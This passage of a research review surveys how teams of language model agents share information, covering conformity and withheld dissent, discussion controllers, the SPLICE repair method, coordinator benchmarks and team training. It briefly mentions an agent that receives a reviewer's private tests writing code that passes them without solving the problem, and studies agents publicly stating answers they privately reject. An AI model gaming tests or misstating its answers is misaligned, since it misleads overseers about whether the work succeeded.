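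The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. A simple keyword search of the original messages reached 43.2%, outscoring four of the five systems that extract facts or write notes in advance. Most such systems assume a single user. They may store a new decision beside the old one without marking which is current, or omit who said what. The best score on questions about changed decisions was 27.1%.

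Yang, Lai and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer came from failing to find the supporting message or failing to use it. Depending on the system, failures to find it occurred on 41% to 79% of the questions, and failures to use it on 7% to 24%. But they had kept only questions that a search-based system failed to answer, which favours questions whose evidence is hard to find. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, to extract and summarize, so a stronger model might have preserved more.

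Later systems have done much better by keeping the original messages and tracking how decisions change. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reached 68.2% in *Propose, Verify, Commit* by storing each message with its author and a link to any message it replaces. If Alice schedules a review for 3 pm and later moves it to 4 pm, the system marks 4 pm as current but keeps the earlier time. It still correctly answered fewer than half the questions about changed decisions or ambiguous terms. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached 63.1% in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* by arranging messages in order and marking which ones update or support others. They argue that even complete evidence is not enough if the model receives it as an unordered list, because the model must then work out which proposals are outdated and which is the final decision.

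These systems benefit from recording who said what. In the group chats, the speaker and the date can determine what a message means and whether it still applies. The same kind of record often made decisions worse in CrossProfile, where the speaker and the date don't change the facts but the models still treated the number of speakers as evidence.

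## Why do groups of models settle on a wrong answer?

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when some members have the right one, either because those members never voice their disagreement or because they voice it without changing anyone's mind. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both possibilities in a mathematical theory of group discussion and tests the theory on nine language models. The results suggest that recent reasoning models seldom hide an answer they still hold privately. More often they privately adopt the majority's answer too, partly because the evidence against it is not shared.

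### How a correct minority grows or disappears

In the theory, each agent has a private answer and a public answer, both of which can be right or wrong. In every round, an agent reads several teammates' latest public answers. It states its private answer if the majority agrees with it; otherwise, it states either the majority's answer or its own. An agent that states its own answer may then reconsider it, and is more likely to do so the more teammates disagree.

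| Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Withholding, c | The chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer |
| Internalization, a | The chance that an agent that withholds its answer also adopts the majority's answer privately |
| Net correction, γ | How much more often reconsidering leads agents to the right answer than away from it |

The last rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is the chance that an agent reconsiders when every teammate it can see disagrees with it, and r is the chance that it is right after reconsidering. If agents always reconsider and are right 80% of the time afterwards, γ is 0.6.

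Suppose 100 agents in a huge team have the right answer and nearly everyone else is wrong. All 100 face a wrong majority. A share c of them withhold their answer, and a share a of those come to adopt the wrong one, so the minority loses 100 × c × a members. The others speak up. Each speaker wins over ρr teammates on average, but also has a chance of ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of the right answer. The difference is γ, so the minority gains 100 × (1 − c) × γ members. It grows only if the gain exceeds the loss:

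(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or c < γ ÷ (γ + a)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical withholding rate. With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, it is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. Halving internalization, a, to 0.25 raises it to 0.6 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71. The table shows the effect of this change on the 100 agents, ignoring the one-round delay before teammates read a statement.

| Withholding | Internalization | Members lost | Members gained | Correct minority |
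|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 20 | 36 | Grows |
| 70% | 0.5 | 35 | 18 | Shrinks |
| 70% | 0.25 | 17.5 | 18 | Barely grows |

If agents never internalize what they say, the threshold is 1. In that case, dissenters who stay silent keep the right answer, and the minority can grow as long as some dissenters speak. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, the minority can't grow even when everyone speaks.

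The formula describes a tiny minority in a very large team. Above the threshold, a team can still reach the right answer if enough agents start with it. Mansuri and colleagues' teams had only four or five agents and three rounds of discussion, so there is no reason to expect a sharp change at exactly 0.55. They test the prediction that discussion helps less the further a team's withholding rate is above its threshold.

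### Counting withheld answers

In the researchers' own hidden-profile task, five agents choose between two job candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each ordinary agent also has two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counts 4 to 3 in favor of the weaker candidate. Up to three informed agents each have four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they count 5 to 4 in favor of the stronger candidate. The stronger candidate always wins when all the findings are pooled.

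Each agent first answers alone. Then, in each of three rounds, it makes a public recommendation and can disclose one private finding, but it can't write arguments. The software also asks the agent for its answer in a separate query described as private. Suppose an agent privately preferred the stronger candidate in the previous round and now sees that most teammates recommend the weaker one.

| New public answer | New private answer | Counted as |
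|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | Voiced dissent |
| Weaker | Stronger | Withholding |
| Weaker | Weaker | Withholding and internalization |

The last row includes agents that honestly changed their minds, for example because a teammate disclosed new evidence, so the withholding rate does not measure only concealed disagreement. For the reasoning models, both the disclosed evidence and the agent's new private answer favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Many of these agents may simply have counted the evidence they could see.

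A private answer is also another output, produced in response to a different request, and not direct evidence of a belief. Mansuri and colleagues treat it only as a measurement. When they asked for both answers in one reply, the private answer moved to the majority less often, so the estimate of internalization depends on how they asked.

Answers can also change without any influence from teammates. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents reconsidered exam questions they had disagreed on and changed 37% of their answers without seeing one another's. Of the answers that stayed the same in that test, 29% switched to another agent's answer when the agents saw one another's choices. Mansuri and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw any dissent, so their net correction rate doesn't show how much of the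 change dissent caused.

### Results for nine models

The researchers told some teams to answer honestly even if no one else agreed, told others to value agreement, and gave the rest no extra instruction. Teams told to value agreement withheld more, as expected. The reasoning models withheld less than the others but were still above their thresholds in all three conditions, because their high internalization lowered those thresholds.

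Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the more withholding exceeded the threshold, the less discussion helped. The researchers measured the gain as the change, from before discussion to after, in the share of tasks on which the team's most common answer was right. They then repeated the test on three other benchmarks. The table lists all four benchmarks from least to most withholding.

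| Task | What a private clue does | Did the gain shrink as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Rules out a wrong option | Yes |
| MuSiQue, questions with several steps | Supplies one step | Unclear |
| Choosing a job candidate | Changes the score by one | Yes |
| MedEInst, medical diagnosis | Is usually neutral, though one clue is decisive | Yes |

Agents seem to dissent more readily when their own clue gives them a clear reason to. The gains were large on HiddenBench but small on MuSiQue and MedEInst. On MuSiQue, reconsidering led agents away from the right answer more often than towards it, so the threshold was zero and the theory predicted no recovery from a wrong majority. Teams still gained a little. The researchers suggest this was because wrong free-text answers varied too much for any one to dominate, and because disclosed evidence remained visible.

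Net correction and the gain are related partly because both rise when agents move to the right answer. Estimating the rates on half of the tasks and the gain on the other half produced the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two measures still overlap.

The theory also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private clues reached the group. Because the theory models only answers and not clues, it can describe why members stay with a majority but not how a new fact changes their minds.

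### What happens when nobody can withhold

In a more direct test on both the job-candidate task and HiddenBench, the software replaced four models' public answers. The researchers recorded their predictions beforehand.

| What each agent appeared to say | Effect on the gain from discussion |
|---|---|
| Always the visible majority's answer (c = 1) | Almost no gain remained |
| Always its own private answer (c = 0) | Rose for GPT-4o-mini, little change for the other three |

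The first result is close to inevitable. If every public answer copies the previous majority, the majority can hardly change, whatever the agents know. The second is more informative. GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash already gave the same answer in public and in private, so hidden dissent can't explain much of their failure.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found wide gaps between agents' private and public answers, but its setup encouraged them. Four agents each chose to approve, block or defer a case, first alone and then after reading vague comments that hinted at a wrong group opinion. The comments came from the benchmark, not from the other agents. All nine models became less accurate after reading them. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 77.6% to 61.2%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 10% to 47% of cases, depending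 on the model, at least three agents were right alone but at most one was right in public.

When the researchers showed the agents one another's original answers, most models returned to about their original accuracy. This could be because the agents had misjudged the group's opinion, or because they copied the revealed answers, most of which were right. The researchers also didn't ask for a private answer after the comments, so it is unclear whether the agents had hidden their views or changed them.

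*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and told them they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of them didn't object in public. Without the pressure to fit in, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, the scoring counted neutral statements as conformity, and an assigned objection differs from a conclusion an agent draws from evidence.

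This experiment also shows that a single objection may have little effect. The discussions then included a scripted message with an open objection and a question about whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the discussions. For GPT-4o, it rose that much in 48%.

### Why did reasoning reduce the gain?

Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest level in Gemini 3.8 Flash. All six then gained more from discussion. Withholding didn't change consistently, but internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction rose.

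Reasoning models tended to share the findings that supported their own recommendation, which helps explain the result. Suppose all five agents are ordinary, so each prefers the weaker candidate. The table shows what each agent sees after the first round of disclosure.

| What each agent discloses | Findings for the stronger candidate | Findings for the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |
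| Its finding for the weaker candidate | 3 | 8 |
| One finding for the stronger candidate | 7 | 4 |
| For comparison: everything | 11 | 8 |

In the second row, the agents have honestly shared their opinions and reasons, and each now has much stronger grounds for the wrong choice. An informed agent in such a group could also change its private answer for reasons other than conformity.

The researchers separately measured how often a team disclosed enough evidence to determine the right answer and how often it then used that evidence correctly. GPT-4o-mini disclosed enough evidence more often than the reasoning models did, but it also failed to integrate that evidence more often. The reasoning models' main weakness on the same task was disclosure. GPT-4o-mini gained more overall, despite being the weaker model.

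This is not a good argument for switching reasoning off in general. The job-candidate task requires little more than counting, so a single agent has little to gain from reasoning. On harder problems, a team without reasoning could start with much worse answers than a team with it, gain more from discussion and still end with worse answers.

Reasoning also helps agents resist a wrong majority when they can check the answer themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials without written reasoning and 6.7% with it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams debated logic puzzles that every agent could read in full. The two strongest influences on success were the agents' individual reasoning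 ability and having different models in the team.

The models in these two experiments were given the whole problem. Members of a hidden-profile team each get only some of the facts, and careful reasoning from a misleading selection of facts leads to the wrong answer. Reasoning may also make agents less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers during debate, compared with 42% to 90% for other models of similar size.

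### When dissent changes nobody's mind

Hao and colleagues measured how correct peers affect GPT-4o's accuracy by controlling its four peers' answers. When three peers agreed on a wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time. When the fourth peer was right, accuracy rose only to 14.0%. It reached 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

Soffer and colleagues found even less benefit from a lone correct participant. In tests without written reasoning, when everyone carried the same group label as the model, one correct answer among the wrong ones lowered conformity only from 16.7% to 16.4%. A single ally helped people much more in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on judging the length of lines, reducing conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

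Dissent can also lead people or models to a wrong answer. In HiddenBench, an agent told to disagree helped GPT-4.1 but hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash. Hao and colleagues compared five GPT-4o agents that read one another's full reasoning with five that reconsidered alone. Reading the others' reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. Both groups scored 77.35% on 4,900 questions, but the discussion used 57% more tokens.

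### Errors in 3,211 failed discussions

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) catalogued errors in multi-round discussions that ended with a wrong answer. Teams of three to seven agents running open models worked on exam questions, finance, code, ethics and multi-step questions. Language models labelled the errors and could give one discussion several labels.

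| Category | Typical error | Share of failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group keeps a wrong interpretation after someone corrects it. | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | The group agrees before anyone has checked the answer. | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks the wrong answer or leaves a conflict unresolved. | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | An agent misses or ignores relevant evidence. | 44.5% |
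| Reasoning and understanding | An agent guesses or misreads the question. | 43.3% |
| Communication | An agent contributes little or nobody challenges a weak argument. | 14.2% |

The most common specific errors were sticking to a wrong interpretation after a correction (62.1%) and premature consensus (59.6%), which resembles the premature submissions in Silo-Bench. New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. First-round errors were more often individual reasoning mistakes, while failures to recover made up a larger share in later rounds.

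The top category nearly restates the outcome, since a group that is offered a correction and still gives a wrong final answer has by definition failed to recover. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful discussions. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%, but premature consensus occurred in 20% of the successes and 71% of the failures.

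That difference is probably overstated, because only the instructions for labelling failures presupposed that something had gone wrong. The researchers built a set of 304 discussions in which each question had one right and one wrong outcome, and a language model labelled them without being told which outcomes were right. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes. Early agreement may be common in all discussions and do harm only when the early answer is wrong.

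The catalogue contains little evidence about undisclosed facts. "Poor information sharing" applied to only 29 discussions, but in many setups every agent had the same material, so there was nothing private to share. Access to evidence had a large effect on two sets of multi-step questions, where giving agents supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Pitre and colleagues also compared the majority's first answer with the final one on six of the datasets. Wrong majorities changed to the right answer in about 34% of cases and right majorities changed to a wrong one in about 9%, so discussion helped on balance. But correct minorities did worse in larger teams. Of the cases where a correct minority either prevailed or lost, it prevailed in 41% for teams of three and 12% for teams of seven.

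### What agents write to each other

Agents may fail to persuade one another partly because they rarely respond to what the others wrote. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) sorted the content of agents' messages into five types. They tested teams of three agents, using two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters each. The table compares debates, in which agents must take opposing sides, with teams whose agents revise their answers after reading everyone else's. The ranges cover both models and three kinds of task.

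| Content | Share of messages, revising teams | Share of messages, opposing sides |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 76–100% | 64–100% |
| Reasoning towards an answer | 60–93% | 95–100% |
| A check of the reasoning or answer | 0–10% | 30–44% |
| A reference to another agent's message | 0–30% | 21–50% |
| A statement that the answer is unchanged | Under 1% | 2–16% |

Agents in the revising teams mostly wrote out their own solutions and seldom explicitly checked any. On general knowledge questions, they referred to another agent in about 1% of messages or fewer. A correct minority answer can go unexamined in such a discussion even though every agent can see it.

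Chun and Ahmed then removed one type of content at a time and reran the tasks. Some of the published effects can't be right as stated. In one setup, removing statements that the answer was unchanged reportedly raised accuracy by 70.42 percentage points from 34.88%, which would exceed 100%. The counts of individual problems are more plausible. Removing the reasoning changed answers from right to wrong on 5.7% of all problems, the largest share for any type of content, and did more harm than good overall. Removing the stated answers corrected more answers than it made wrong, as one would expect if agents sometimes follow an answer they see instead of checking the reasoning behind it.

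## Do better protocols or newer models close the gap?

Better protocols can close the gap on HiddenBench. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solve simple two-agent puzzles almost every time without a special protocol. But gains are much smaller on tasks that involve outside software, and teams still lose a lot of accuracy on tasks built from real documents.

Remedies also provide evidence about causes, because if repairing one stage restores a team's accuracy, that stage was a bottleneck in that task. CAMOC provided such evidence for the organization of sorting, the exchange-then-decide protocol for disclosure, relay inference for the opening of a maze conversation, and probability correction for biased messages. Most remedies change several stages at once, however, which makes the bottleneck harder to identify.

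### Asking for missing evidence

In an ordinary HiddenBench discussion, agents speak in a fixed order. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces that order with a controller, software that decides after each message what the team needs next. The controller has no access to the answer and adds no facts of its own.

After each message, every agent states a probability for each option. From these probabilities and the transcript, the software calculates six measures: the group's uncertainty, the disagreement between agents, the repetition in the latest message, the new evidence in it, the length of the discussion, and whether the group is agreeing too early. The last one is

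premature consensus = average probability of the leading option × (1 − new evidence)

Premature consensus counts only early in the discussion, when the leading option is above 70% and the score for new evidence (from 0 to 1) is below 0.3. If the agents in the evacuation task put East Town at 80% after a message with an evidence score of 0.1, premature consensus is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

The simplest controller follows fixed rules:

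| Situation | Request | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, little recent evidence | Look for weak assumptions and contrary evidence | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Strong disagreement | Explain the private evidence behind your view | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Repetitive or uninformative messages | State a new fact and which options it supports or rules out | The agent that has spoken least |
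| Anything else | Give facts that distinguish the options | The agent that has spoken least |

Suppose the agents keep repeating that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and D has spoken least. The controller asks D for a new fact, D mentions the fire, and C can then connect the fire with the supply truck in the tunnel. The controller allows a vote only when a minimum number of rounds has passed, one option has strong support, disagreement is low, and the agreement doesn't look premature. Otherwise the discussion continues up to a round limit. In other versions, a small neural network or a language model chooses the request.

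#### What the calibration guarantees

Babu and colleagues also wanted a statistical guarantee for the controller's choices. They combine the six measures into one score, the discussion loss, which is lower when the discussion seems to be going better. The software tries every possible request on a copy of the discussion and compares the results:

regret = loss after the chosen request − lowest loss after any request

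The researchers first record the controller's regrets in a set of calibration discussions. Suppose 19 of these discussions reach round 3 and the target is 90%. The threshold for round 3 is the 18th smallest regret, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If a new discussion is statistically like the calibration discussions, the regret of the controller's choice in that round has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold. When the regret exceeds the threshold, the software uses the request with the lowest loss instead.

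The guarantee does not cover whether the team's answer is correct, since a discussion can have a low loss because everyone confidently agrees on the wrong option. The guarantee also applies to one round at a time, and replacing requests in early rounds may make later rounds differ from the calibration discussions.

The calibration apparently adds little accuracy. Averaged over 12 models, the rule-based controller scored 83.0% with it and 82.4% without it. The comparison is approximate because the calibrated scores appear to cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, as they are all multiples of 1/45. The check also takes many model calls. With four agents and four possible requests, each round needs at least 20, of which 16 are for trial messages and four are for the agents' new probabilities. Once the software has tried every request, it could simply use the best one.

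#### Results on HiddenBench

| Model | Fixed speaking order | All the facts, no discussion | Rule-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.7% | 69.9% | 83.0% |

The table suggests different bottlenecks for different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could nearly always use the facts when it had them all, so its teams must have lost accuracy because agents did not share facts or did not use them in the discussion. Qwen3-4B failed most tasks even with all the facts, so better disclosure alone could not have raised its accuracy to 73.3%. The controller also helps agents integrate facts by asking them to explain which options a fact rules out, and it gives them several turns to reason, whereas the agents with all the facts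 had no discussion.

Babu and colleagues then removed one type of request at a time. Accuracy fell most without the two requests that asked the agent that had spoken least for facts, which supports Li and colleagues' view that disclosure is the main problem on HiddenBench. But the benchmark suits this remedy unusually well, since one new fact from each agent can reveal nearly everything.

On a second set of tasks, which involved planning group trips, the best controller averaged 66.8%, compared with 49.8% for a fixed speaking order. Agents with all the facts and no discussion reached only 36.6%, so integrating the facts was hard.

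### Adding a missing link between agents

Many teams work as a pipeline in which each agent reads only the outputs of the agents directly before it. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of planning a trip abroad. One agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country, but the agent that checks visas never learns about the stop, so the itinerary omits a transit visa.

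Their method, SPLICE, tries to repair such gaps after the pipeline has produced an answer:

1. A small model predicts the score of each answer, and SPLICE selects the requests with the lowest predictions.
2. It adds the one missing link that seems most likely to change the answer.
3. The agent at the start of the link writes a message about what the receiver lacks.
4. The receiver and all later agents run again and produce a new answer.
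5. A trained model compares the two runs and decides which answer to keep.

In one case, a user asked for a captcha image and a unique identifier. The first agent obtained both from an online service, but the last agent never received them and reported that it had no results. When the two agents had a direct link, the last agent gave the user both.

A new link can also make an answer worse, because a message may contain the sender's conclusions as well as its evidence. Suppose the flight agent reports the stop but wrongly adds that short stops never require a visa. The visa agent now has the fact it was missing, but it may abandon the correct rule. On 535 training requests, the links that SPLICE chose changed 115 answers, improving 70 and making 45 worse.

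SPLICE therefore accepts a new answer only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

chance of improvement × (1 − predicted score) > chance of harm × predicted score

Replacing an answer risks a larger loss when the original seems better. In one case, the original answer correctly explained that a link-shortening service had failed because an access token was missing. After SPLICE added a link, the last agent wrote a smooth tutorial that no longer mentioned the failure. SPLICE estimated a 37% chance of improvement, a 6% chance of harm and a score of 0.94 for the original answer. It kept the original because the expected gain, 0.37 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.022, was smaller than the expected loss, 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056. Accepting the tutorial would have lowered the actual score from 1 to 0.

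These are the results on ToolBench, a benchmark of requests that require online services:

| Method | Average score | Requests fully served | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 63.5% | 91 of 230 | 1.00 |
| Add every missing link | 65.1% | 79 of 230 | 1.75 |
| SPLICE on half of the requests | 68.6% | 103 of 230 | 1.44 |

Adding every link raised the average score but spoiled some complete answers. SPLICE improved both measures, although much of its gain did not come from delivering evidence. Rerunning the same agents without any new message, while still choosing between the old and new answers, raised the score to 66.7%, which accounts for 3.2 of SPLICE's 5.1-point gain. Removing only the key fact from SPLICE's messages lowered the score by 1.1 points. Missing links were a bottleneck, but a second attempt with a good way to choose between answers helped more.

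Gong and colleagues also compared SPLICE with other methods, including a version of Consilience adapted to decide whether to accept a repair. The adapted version raised the ToolBench score by only half a point. Consilience was originally used to control discussions, so this result is little evidence of how well it works for that purpose.

#### Messages that hide the evidence

Additional messages can hurt performance even when all the key facts arrive. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the team tasks in *TeamGym* from contracts, company filings, tax rules, medical papers and software code. For each task, they identified a minimal set of key facts that together support the answer but leave it uncertain if any one is missing.

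In one experiment, teams of agents had to apply tax rules. Some agents had the key facts, while others had only background documents. The final decision maker read all the messages and was right 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from the agents without key facts and reran only the final decision step, accuracy rose to 68.9%. When the agents without key facts had no background documents either, deleting their messages made no detectable difference.

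The messages with the key facts were the same before and after the deletion, so the decision maker had failed to use evidence it already had. The experiment doesn't show whether the problem was the length of the other messages, distracting details or contradictions, but it does show why "share everything" can be bad advice when agents have long documents instead of a few short facts.

### Putting one agent in charge

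A central coordinator can ask each agent for what the team needs, but it first has to work out who needs to know what. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 110 scenarios. Each has 2 to 6 agents and 7 to 13 pieces of information, including a tip on writing instructions that is useful only to the coordinator. The coordinator assigns the pieces to agents in one test and writes the agents' instructions in another. It passes only if every agent gets all the pieces it needs and no others.

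| Coordinator | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% |
| Average of 33 models | 17.2% |

This is a strict standard. With three agents and ten pieces, the coordinator must decide 30 times whether an agent should get a piece. If it makes each decision correctly 97% of the time, it passes only 40% of such scenarios.

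When assigning pieces of information, models gave agents an average of about 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario, and GPT-5.5 averaged about one for every two scenarios. Some of these pieces could do harm. For example, a programming agent that receives the reviewer's private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. When several agents needed the same background, models also failed to give it to 12% to 45% of them, depending on the type of team and the agent's role.

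PerspectiveGap scores only the coordinator's output. No team carried out the instructions, so we don't know how many of these errors would have led to a wrong answer.

Park and colleagues found that coordinators can ask questions that are too narrow. On financial tasks with two Qwen3 models, teams whose agents took turns beat teams with a coordinator by 17.8 points when each agent had one key fact. The lead grew to 31.4 points when one agent had all the key facts but one. In that case, 99.2% of the agents with key facts spoke, so the coordinator had contacted the right agents. But it often asked them for only part of what they knew.

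The researchers then kept the order of speakers but replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute", and the coordinator's extra disadvantage in the concentrated case disappeared. The narrow questions had therefore led the agents to leave out relevant facts, even though the agents answered what they were asked.

Partial central control may work better than full control or none. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) compared different amounts of delegation, and an intermediate amount had the highest average accuracy in five of six settings. When all the data fit into one prompt, another option is to skip the discussion and give one model everything, as in the full-information baseline. In *GenCoord* (2026), a trained model given both agents' views in one prompt completed all 240 trials.

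### Computing the joint answer with code

A program can remove arithmetic and logic errors, but only when working with the information it receives. For example, the formula Chu and Shen used to pool probabilities could not make up for reports that left out the details.

*On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, 2026) replaces the agents with logic programs, which a language model coordinates. The puzzle is to work out who lives in each of four houses and each house's colour, pet and drink. The three agents have different rules. The shared facts are that Bob lives in house 2 and Carol in house 3. Agent C has a rule that David doesn't live in house 1, so it can deduce that Alice does. Agent A has a rule that Alice's house is red, so it can then deduce that house 1 is red. The coordinator has to ask the agents in a useful order,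 because each deduction can make another possible.

The team solved the puzzle with language model agents, but partly through unsupported guesses. The agents ruled out possibilities that their own rules did not exclude, 4 in one run and 12 in another. With logic programs instead, every deduction was valid, but the coordinator kept repeating unproductive questions and the team got stuck after five rounds of progress. The logic programs did solve the puzzle in an exploratory version with extra checks on the coordinator's plans.

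The evidence is weak because it comes from single runs on one puzzle. Still, it illustrates that correct reasoning by every agent is not enough if nobody organizes the exchange. The experiment doesn't test the more obvious use of code, which is to collect all the rules and have one program solve the puzzle.

### Training models to collaborate

Most language models learn to solve problems alone, so training them in teams might improve communication directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes a method that uses a simple game. A table rates four options −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes. Each agent sees part of the table, and the team has to find the option with the highest total.

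Because the game is so simple, software can calculate the probability that each option is best given what an agent knows. It measures how far the team is from the answer with

team surprisal = −Σ log₂(probability an agent's information gives the correct option)

where the sum runs over all agents. Suppose a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. Each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating a known rating is worth nothing, and inventing one brings a penalty. The software values a question by what a truthful reply would add. It also rewards agents for using what they have heard in their own choices and calculations.

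The researchers then tested the models on tasks that were not part of the training:

| Model | HiddenBench, before and after | Silo-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 75.0% | 63.5% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% → 71.9% | 67.0% → 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% → 40.0% | 33.3% → 39.0% |

When Qwen3-8B was trained in the same game but rewarded only for the team's final result, it reached 67.3% on HiddenBench and 68.3% on Silo-Bench. The detailed rewards therefore made a clear difference on HiddenBench but hardly any on Silo-Bench.

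After training, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of private facts on HiddenBench, up from 68.5%. Across three benchmarks and all three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. Information withholding did not improve, at 18.5% before training and 18.7% after.

The experimental setup can affect scores more than training does. Qwen3-8B teams scored 64.2% on HiddenBench before any training in this study, but only 14.9% with a fixed speaking order in Babu and colleagues' experiment. The gains in the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

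Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B teams by rewarding only the quality of the final decision. On financial tasks with teams of four, a size that was new to the trained model for this kind of task, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. To find out why, they combined conversations and final decisions from the trained and untrained versions:

| Conversation | Final decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
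| Untrained | Untrained | 50.0% |
| Untrained | Trained | 49.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 56.6% |
| Trained | Trained | 56.8% |

The scores cover only tasks that both versions finished, so they are higher than the averages above. Nearly all the improvement came from better conversations. For example, every agent spoke in 82.5% of the conversations on the four-agent tasks, up from 62.5%.

However, broader participation does not always lead to better answers. In a separate experiment on contracts, training raised the score from 12.0% to 22.4%, and the coordinator learned to question every agent. On merger agreements, which were not part of the training, the coordinator also questioned every agent, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

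### Do stronger models solve the problem by themselves?

Strong models can share information well when the task is small and the need to share is obvious. In *AsymPuzl*, a study presented at ESANN, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2026) gave two agents different views of a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows the order of the shapes but not their colours, while Bob knows each shape's colour but not the order. Each has to reconstruct the whole row, and they can exchange messages for up to three turns per shape.

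GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved nearly every puzzle. GPT-5 usually sent everything it could see and finished within two turns, even with 20 shapes. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B did well on short rows, but on longer ones they exchanged a few shapes at a time and their messages became confused. With 20 shapes, Claude 3.5 solved 80% of the puzzles and Llama solved none.

Cadet and colleagues also varied the feedback that agents received after each turn. These are the results for five shapes, with 30 puzzles in each condition:

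| Model | No feedback | Errors in the agent's own solution | Errors in both agents' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.7% | 100% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% |

Feedback on an agent's own solution helped or did no harm, but adding the partner's errors to that feedback hurt the weaker models. The researchers suspect that agents tried to correct mistakes in a solution they could not see.

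These puzzles lack most of the difficulties that defeat larger teams. Each agent has only one partner and can fit its whole view into one message, which can be any length. No shared facts favour a wrong answer, and combining the views only requires matching shapes by name. HiddenBench has none of these advantages, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did far worse there in teams than alone.

On TeamGym, a harder test, average accuracy across eight models fell by 22.9 percentage points when the key facts were divided among a team instead of given to one agent. It fell by another 19.9 points when each agent had to find its key facts in source documents. In one tax task, for example, an agent might have to find a $5,012 payment to a worker called George before it could report it. The researchers had checked that GPT-5.5 could solve every task at least once when given all the key facts.

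The second drop occurs because an agent can be willing to share and still not recognize which sentence in a long document the team needs, a difficulty that HiddenBench and Silo-Bench mostly avoid. The limit on message length also matters, even for a strong model. On two sets of legal tasks that required this kind of search, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with a 32-token limit and 78.6% with a 128-token limit. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

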